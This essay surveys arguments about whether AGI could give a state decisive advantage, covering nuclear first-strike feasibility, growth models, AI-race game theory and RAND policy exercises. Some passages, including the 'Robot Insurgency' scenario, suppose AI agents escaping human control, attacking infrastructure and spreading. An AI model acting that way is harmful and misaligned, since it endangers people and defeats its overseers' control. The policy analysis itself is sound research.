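A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned. An attack that depended on a thousand independent steps, each 99.9 per cent likely to succeed, would have only a 37 per cent chance of complete success. Planners would build in spares, but some failures would happen together. The attacker also cannot rehearse against the real enemy, so a leader would have to risk the country on a forecast that nobody could check. For the same reason, Fearon doubts that even a very intelligent machine could reliably estimate its own chance of success.

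The defender can make the problem harder still:

- **Decoys** multiply the targets that the attacker has to find and tell apart.
- **Randomisation** defeats prediction. If a general chooses a plan by tossing a coin in private, an AI cannot know the result in advance, however clever it is.
- **Air-gapping**, which means physically separating a computer from outside networks, protects launch systems from hackers.
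- **New hiding places** are available if the oceans become transparent. One suggestion is to put American missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russian ones in Lake Baikal.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles that change course unpredictably are hard to intercept, and cheap decoys can overwhelm the system that tracks the missiles. A state that could no longer rely on missiles could send a bomb by undersea drone or smuggle it into the enemy's country in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon considers the reply that AGI would detect all such smuggling, but he is sceptical.

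Other sources reach similar conclusions about a partly successful first strike. Luisa Rodriguez's interview with the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describes even a 95 per cent effective strike as an enormous gamble. Against 600 warheads, it would leave 30. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers miniature drones that would jam missile launchers with small explosions, and concludes that dozens of warheads might still work.

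These arguments apply to states that have arranged their forces well and have time to adjust them. Moving submarines into a lake, for example, is a good response to better sensors only if the state does it in time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposing side, pointing out that a successful first strike could start and end a war within hours. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open periods of vulnerability before the weaker side adapts.

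Fearon also expects AI to make conventional forces more effective against countries without nuclear weapons. A leading state might therefore gain great power over most of the world but still be unable to dictate to China, Russia or the United States.

### What is hard to imagine

Rendall and colleagues think Fearon dismisses superintelligence too easily. Fearon doubts the value of trying to define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

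They make that reply about AI that escapes human control, not about nuclear deterrence. On deterrence they go further, suggesting that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The gorillas would think of strength and teeth but not of rifles.

The comparison weakens Fearon's list of countermeasures, because each one is designed for a method of attack that somebody has already thought of. But his strongest points don't depend on such a list. No mind can predict a coin toss without the necessary information, and an attacker who cannot test a plan has reason to doubt it, whatever the plan is. A superintelligence might still find a way to make testing unnecessary, and nobody can confidently estimate how likely that is.

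Fearon reasonably replies that if people may assume AI has any power that physics allows, they cannot compare policies, because no defence would work. Racing would also make little sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. The gorilla comparison further weakens the case for racing, because a machine that far beyond its makers might not obey them. Rendall and colleagues themselves say that the real question is whether humans would remain in control.

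### Winning by growth

A state might also become dominant without a wonder weapon, by growing much faster than everyone else. An economy eight times as large as another normally stays eight times as large if both grow at the same steady rate. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on more artificial workers, who would produce more output, so growth would keep accelerating.

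Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's growth rate is always proportional to the size of its economy. One country starts twice as large as its rival and at first grows at 10 per cent a year, while the rival grows at 5 per cent. Its economy is three times the size of its rival's after five years and eleven times after nine. But the calculation leaves out trade, shared ideas and limits on land and energy, which could help the smaller country or slow the larger one.

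*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), defines the idea more carefully as a lead that reinforces itself so strongly that the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter. The report's model tracks the gaps between leader and follower in AI quality, how widely AI is used, and computing hardware. Copying narrows these gaps, but they widen if wider use produces better AI, if better AI spreads faster, or if the profits pay for more hardware.

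In the simplest case, with plenty of hardware and no intelligence explosion, a lead grows if

β × ρ > a × b

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology widens use, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which the two gaps would close if left alone. If *a* and *b* are both 20 per cent a year, *a* × *b* is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.25, their product is 0.0625, which is more than 0.04, so the leader pulls away. If both are 0.15, their product is only 0.0225, so the follower catches up. A modest difference in feedback can therefore determine whether a lead is temporary or permanent.

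Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with different assumptions. In about a fifth of the runs, the two sides converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. In the rest, the lead was technically self-reinforcing but small, averaging about 30 per cent after twenty years. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 per cent of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap.

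Sytsma warns against reading "about half" as a forecast. The computer chose the strength of the feedback from AI to further AI progress at random between −0.30 and 0.50. Any value above zero counted as an explosion, so more than 60 per cent of the runs began with an explosion built in. The upper limit of 0.50 rests on a guess that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would stay out of the follower's reach. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it.

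The results are more useful for showing when a follower can still respond. Sytsma tested a strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure, starting when the leader was already five times richer. The restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an explosion, though there were only about 80 of these. They prevented it in only 12 per cent of the cases with an explosion. Acting earlier helped in both kinds of case.

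Even a 100-fold economic lead might not be decisive, because it might not bring military or political control. Sytsma leaves open whether it would, and the American economy is already hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States does not control North Korea.

### The doubtful steps

*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, concentrates on the difference between having AI and having power. It sets out five mechanisms by which the United States or China might gain or lose geopolitical power as AGI develops, follows the competition through four phases, and concludes that AGI does not automatically lead to dominance. Including losses is useful because a government that rushed unreliable AI into its army, for instance, could end up weaker than a rival that waited.

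The first of the five steps now looks likely, certainly within the forty-year life of a submarine and quite possibly within a few years. Some state will almost inevitably be first, probably the United States as things stand, but it is uncertain whether it would be clearly ahead. How long a lead would last is even less certain, because theft could erase an advantage of months, or an intelligence explosion could widen it.

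The fourth step is the least likely if the rival has nuclear weapons and time to protect them. It is much more plausible against other countries. Rivals can prevent the fifth step without attacking the leader's data centres, by copying its models, dispersing their forces, pooling their resources or bargaining. All of these work better if rivals start early.

The news of 2026 matters more as evidence about an explosion than about the first step, the arrival of powerful AI. In the example at the start, making that arrival certain would raise the chance of a decisive advantage only from 9.6 to 12 per cent, while doubling the chance of an explosion, from 25 to 50 per cent, would raise it to about 19 per cent. Estimates of the chance of an explosion should improve because METR and OpenAI can keep measuring how much AI speeds up research, but estimates of whether a first strike would work probably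 will not, because nobody can test one.

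## Do models and exercises of an AI race favour racing or restraint?

An AI that escapes control could harm its makers' rivals as badly as its makers, so both sides in an AI race have some reason to be careful. Researchers have built several mathematical models to find out when that reason is strong enough to prevent a race, and the results seem to conflict. In some models, both rivals hold back if the potential catastrophe is bad enough, but in one its size makes no difference. Most of the conflict comes from different assumptions about whether the rival will go ahead regardless and whether one state's caution lowers the danger for everyone.

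The earliest of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. Care slows a team down, and only the winner's care affects the chance of disaster.

In a version with two teams, each team scores its own safe success as 1, a disaster as 0, and the other team's safe success as 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. Care also runs from 0 to 1 and equals the chance of avoiding disaster, but each increase in care reduces speed by the same amount. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the other team can overtake by cutting its care to slightly more than Δ below the leader's. It will want to do so whenever the leader's care is above Δ / *e*, so the leader cuts its care to that level. With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 1, which makes defeat as bad as disaster,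 the leader's care falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With the same lead and an *e* of 0.5, the chance is 60 per cent. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely careful.

More surprisingly, this race is more dangerous when the teams know each other's progress. Two teams that know they are exactly level will keep cutting safety precautions until none are left, because the slightest cut wins. If neither knows who is ahead, the same cut only slightly improves a team's chance of winning.

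In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon object that this model doesn't explain why anyone invests in the race. Later models therefore give each state a choice between racing and holding back.

### Adding loss of control to the payoffs

People who favour racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent their view with these payoffs to each state:

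| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

Racing has the higher payoff in both columns. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the numbers. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation could make AI safer. The result is a stag hunt, in which each state wants to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

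The step that concerns catastrophe does not change anyone's best reply, since 4 still beats 3 and 1 still beats 0. They apply it only when both states race, but a state that races alone can lose control of its AI too. Suppose instead that any race, by one state or both, costs each of them *k*:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 − k |
| State races | 4 − k | 2 − k |

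If k is above 1, the best reply to restraint is restraint. But k appears twice in the right-hand column, so the best reply to a racing rival is still to race, however large k is. Restraint becomes the better reply only if a second racer adds enough danger of its own. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so the exact value of 1 doesn't matter.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They think no rival is certain to do so, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They also argue that a race leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need stronger AI, both to study and to help with the work. That may be true of some technical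 problems, but a test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

Abraham and colleagues, who work at RAND, turn the same idea into a formula. The first country to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay *c*, which stands for misuse, war and loss of control together. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x* of being first, but x is less than a half. Mutual restraint is stable if

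c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

The right-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before it counts the danger. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. These are the payoffs for a smaller and a larger c:

| | Both hold back | Accelerate alone | Hold back alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

When c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. When c is 3, a country that trusts its rival holds back, but one that expects its rival to accelerate does better, by 3 to 1, if it accelerates too.

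In a second version, the countries develop AI over many rounds, any of which may bring AGI, and earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Suppose c is 1 and each country keeps to one strategy throughout. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as steady development earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. The required difference rises to 1 if the chance is 50 per cent, and to 9 if it is 90 per cent. An agreement therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer. Steady development also may not earn more than acceleration at all.

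### When a moratorium is in a state's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Their model has four variables:

- **The capability gap** is how far the front-runner is ahead of the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage** runs from 0, where winning brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
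- **The cost of losing control**, *C*, is measured against the benefit of a safe win, which counts as 1.
- **Technological uncertainty** is meant to capture doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations it works as luck in who wins.

A state can race or pause. There is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for everyone if a racing state wins, and none if a pausing state wins.

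The model has four outcomes, depending on the variables. In *harmony*, both states pause. In *preemption*, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe. In *trust*, both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to. In *subversion*, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Take two equal states, a winner who takes everything, and little luck (an uncertainty of 0.1). Racing against a pausing rival then raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Roussel and colleagues' formulas give these payoffs:

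| Cost of losing control | If the rival pauses: pause / race | If the rival races: pause / race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.06 / 0.28 | Preemption |
| 5 | 0.50 / 0.08 | −0.43 / −0.33 | Trust |
| 10 | 0.50 / −0.53 | −1.04 / −1.08 | Harmony |

Preemption changes to trust when C reaches about 1.6, and trust changes to harmony at about 8.9. Both thresholds fall if winning matters less or luck matters more. They are 0.8 and 5.9 with a winner's advantage of 0.7, and 0.8 and 2.2 with an uncertainty of 0.2.

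Subversion appears when one state is well ahead. If the leader would win an even contest 88 per cent of the time, it pauses whatever the laggard does once C is above about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. In this model, the leader is the first to want a pause and the laggard is harder to persuade, whereas American critics of a moratorium worry that the United States would throw away its lead.

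The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys. In the largest, which covered more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10 per cent or more. But those researchers were judging advanced AI in general, while the model uses the difference between the risk from racing and the risk from pausing. Roussel and colleagues get a difference of 15 points only by assuming that a pause removes all the danger. The same figure also sets how much speed a state gains by racing, so lowering the risk to 5 per cent reduces that gain too.

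The word "pause" is misleading too. When both states pause in this model, they still race, but slowly and carefully, and one of them builds superintelligence safely and wins. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called in October 2025 for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the institute. The seven argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because leaders are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. That evidence shows growing concern, but not how any government ranks catastrophe against defeat by a rival.

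### Why a shared catastrophe might deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In his model, two states already have an AI they could deploy, and each is deciding whether to go first. The first to deploy takes the prize if the AI is safe, but both suffer equally if it is not.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each state 1,000. The state that deploys first can expect

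0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130

The other can expect −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. Both figures are very bad, but going first is better by 70. If the catastrophe meant a loss of a million instead, both figures would be far worse, but the difference would still be 70 because the loss is the same on both sides and cancels out.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prize values in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. In the example, a state will deploy once the prize is worth more than 12.5, although the venture has a positive expected value only above 262.5. A worse catastrophe raises the second threshold but not the first, so the region grows.

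Mutual distrust can strengthen the incentive to race. If each state believes its own AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe but its rival's only 70 per cent, the expected loss from letting the rival go first is 300 instead of 200. The advantage of deploying first rises from 70 to 170, and the size of the possible catastrophe now affects the decision, because a bigger one gives each state more reason to hurry. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would slow anyone down unless it changed who bears the losses from accidents or who shares the winnings. Amodei's response to the incident that alarmed him in 2026 fits this only partly. He asked for a slowdown, but only for as long as America's lead allowed.

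### What the models really disagree about

Tan's calculation includes two possible futures, one in which a state deploys and one in which its rival does, but leaves out a third in which neither deploys yet. Tan explains his difference from Abraham and colleagues in much the same way, saying that they model the choice before a race begins, while he models a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default.

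The third future is easy to add. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys if this state waits, and suppose that waiting costs nothing if the rival waits too. With Tan's other numbers unchanged:

| Cost of catastrophe to each state | Deploy now | Wait | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −130 | −200q | 65% |
| 2,000 | −330 | −400q | 82.5% |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000q | 96.5% |

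The catastrophe now matters a great deal. A state that thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to deploy should deploy first in the top two rows and wait in the third. The harm from a catastrophe cancels out completely only when q is 100 per cent. Abraham and colleagues then agree with Tan, because in their model too the best reply to a rival that is sure to accelerate is to accelerate.

Tan also assumes that more research time makes AI safer, but his deployment rule compares going first with going second at a single moment. If waiting a year raised the chance of safety from 80 to 90 per cent, the expected payoff would rise from −130 to −20 for the first state to deploy and from −200 to −100 for the other. Both states would be better off waiting if each could trust the other to wait too.

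Roussel and colleagues go further, with a model in which a state may pause even against a rival that is certainly racing. They make a different assumption about risk, which is that no catastrophe occurs if the pausing state wins. That state still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, so pausing lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12.3 per cent. If C is large enough, this reduction of 2.7 percentage points outweighs the better chance of victory from racing.

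| Model | Is the rival's decision open? | Does caution lower the risk if the rival races? | Does a worse catastrophe encourage restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | No | No | No |
| Abraham and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, if each trusts the other |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if the cautious state might win | Yes, eventually even against a racing rival |

On the first assumption, Abraham and colleagues are probably closer to the present situation than Tan. China's public plans and spending do not show an all-out effort to reach AGI, so the United States should not assume that China is racing. Tan's assumption would fit much better if two projects were each weeks from finishing and neither could see what the other was doing.

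The second assumption is harder to judge. A state that develops AI more carefully might still win, as Roussel and colleagues suppose. A state that stops cannot win, so it can lower the risk only by affecting how its rival behaves. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, it could do this by giving the rival a larger lead. In the example with an e of 1, if the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.6, the leader could take three times as much care, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 40 per cent. That helps only if the leader uses the extra time for safety, and a government that thinks its rival reckless will not count on it.

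### Liability and shared prizes

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would hold, so he looks for ways to change the payoffs, such as liability. A state or company would have to deposit a large sum with an independent custodian before deploying a powerful AI, and would lose the money if it deployed without a safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit must be twice each state's loss from a catastrophe, or 2,000 in the example, to make a state as cautious as a planner who cared about both sides equally.

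He accepts that nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the scheme works best for disasters that people would survive. The deposit may also be larger than his own scheme requires. He says a state loses the deposit whenever it deploys without certification, whether or not disaster follows, but his formula counts the loss only in the 20 per cent of cases that end in disaster. If the loss were certain, 400 would be enough. The bigger problem is that no authority could make the United States or China pay a deposit, so liability is a more promising way to restrain companies than governments.

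His other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a treaty that guarantees the loser part of the wealth AI creates. Small shares do little to prevent deployment. If the loser is promised a quarter of the prize, the prize value at which states deploy rises from 12.5 to only 25. With a prize worth 100, the loser's share would have to be about 44 per cent to prevent deployment. The promise is also hard to believe, because a winner with a decisive advantage could keep everything. It is more credible if the advantage is modest, but then the race is less urgent.

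A moratorium depends less on the winner's generosity, but each side has to know that the other is complying. Tan expects monitoring to calm rivals while both are far from the goal. Near the end of the race, it could have the opposite effect, because a laggard that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system first. He therefore wants states to combine monitoring with prize-sharing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think large data centres will be fairly easy to monitor for now, but expect monitoring to become harder as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

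### Self-defeating or clarifying?

The belief that the winner takes nearly everything makes Tan's race hard to stop, but in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman treat the same belief as a reason not to race. They warn of war and loss of control, and argue that even a safe victory could damage the winner's own democracy by giving a few people enormous power. They conclude that the two superpowers are in a stag hunt and should cooperate to control superintelligence.

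The two arguments are compatible, because a race can be foolish for everyone and still be hard to leave. *The Manhattan Trap* is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a race is safe because the stakes are high. It is a weaker reply to someone who agrees about the dangers but is sure that China will race anyway. That person needs evidence about China or a way to influence it.

In "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues instead that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. She has a point, since a long, secret competition gives each side years to imagine the worst about the other, and hidden programmes can provoke preventive attacks. But her argument rests mostly on transparency, which states could have without the speed. Two rivals who know they are level are also the most dangerous case in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.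 Openness would help most if it showed that one side was far ahead or that neither was close to a breakthrough.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A government that cannot trust its rival to hold back could threaten to stop that rival by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If all states expected this, they would have little reason to race.

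In the payoff table, the threat reduces the 4 that a state gets by racing alone. It is attractive because it needs little trust and no treaty, and because data centres are easier to damage than submarines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could allow more time for safety research and negotiation, but they are unsure whether it would do more good than harm.

They question how long it would work, because better algorithms and chips will keep reducing the need for enormous data centres, leaving saboteurs fewer obvious targets. They expect security to improve too. If AI companies learn to keep out spies and hackers, only missiles will be left, and the threat of quiet sabotage will become a threat of war between nuclear powers. They also worry that states in such a standoff will train their AI to outwit and overpower opponents, which could make it harder to control.

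*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* focuses on what would trigger an attack. Nobody knows what a project looks like just before it reaches superintelligence, so each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, in what the essay calls a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that thought it could finish before being attacked would also have a reason to speed up.

An example with invented numbers shows how serious the problem of the trigger is. Suppose that in any year there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is on the verge of superintelligence. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would detect this 90 per cent of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of other years. Only about 27 per cent of alarms would then be correct. If every alarm led to an attack, almost three in four attacks would hit a project that posed no immediate threat. Better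 intelligence would help, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

Rivals might also carry out sabotage rather than only threaten it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperation brings the most growth but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Both countries therefore commit sabotage in the basic game, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal relies on the fear of sabotage to keep the peace. Root also adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the rivalry more unstable. The prospects improve only when Root includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, which could give both countries a reason to cooperate against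 the spread of the technology.

All these threats and agreements depend on what leaders believe, as Mueller emphasises in his chapter. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks alike. In the example where accelerating alone gains 2, suppose that Washington puts the shared cost at 3 and Beijing puts it at 1. Washington would hold back if Beijing did, but Beijing will accelerate regardless, so Washington accelerates too. Evidence about loss of control could therefore convince one government completely and still leave the race unchanged. Both governments can also hold back because they wrongly believe the cost is 3 when it is really 1.

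### What officials do in exercises

RAND has tried to observe how such beliefs affect decisions in its "Day After AGI" exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour format in which ten to sixteen people play senior members of the US National Security Council and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players discuss a crisis, agree on advice for the president, and then learn how events have developed, usually for the worse. Note-takers record which questions the decisions depend on and what the players wish they had.

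The exercise closest to the decisive-advantage argument is "Two Moonshots", which RAND ran six times. Players first hear from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then tells the government that it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks for help.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in their own *Infinite Potential* report, found that players' advice depended on what they expected from being first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players often suggested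 more investment, looser energy rules and access to government data for AI companies. They also wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether an announced breakthrough was real and any advantage from it would last.

"Robot Insurgency" describes an exercise about a different fear. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading around the world. RAND ran the exercise four times in 2025, with 50 players. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior.

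The players struggled mainly because the possible culprits called for incompatible responses. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if a runaway AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They looked for measures useful in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres. They also found that the government had no plan for shutting down compromised machines and too little ability to analyse a hostile AI quickly.

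RAND has since run other scenarios. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. RAND has held hundreds of simulations in all, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

These exercises are good at revealing gaps. If several groups of experienced people ask for the same missing plan, somebody should probably write it. The exercises also support the models on one point, since players weighed the advantage of being first against the shared danger, and their advice varied with how they judged the two.

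The exercises are much weaker evidence of what governments would do. The players had two hours, answered to no voters and had nothing at stake, and many had never held high office. The designers adjusted the "Robot Insurgency" scenario between runs, and RAND's analysts decided which parts of the discussions mattered. Girven, also writing for RAND, describes the goal as preparedness, not prediction.

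The scenarios also assume answers to some of the most important questions. In "Two Moonshots", players start with a report that China is racing, so their reactions are not evidence of how likely such a race is. And because the players sit on an American committee, the exercise cannot show whether China's leaders would also show restraint if America did.
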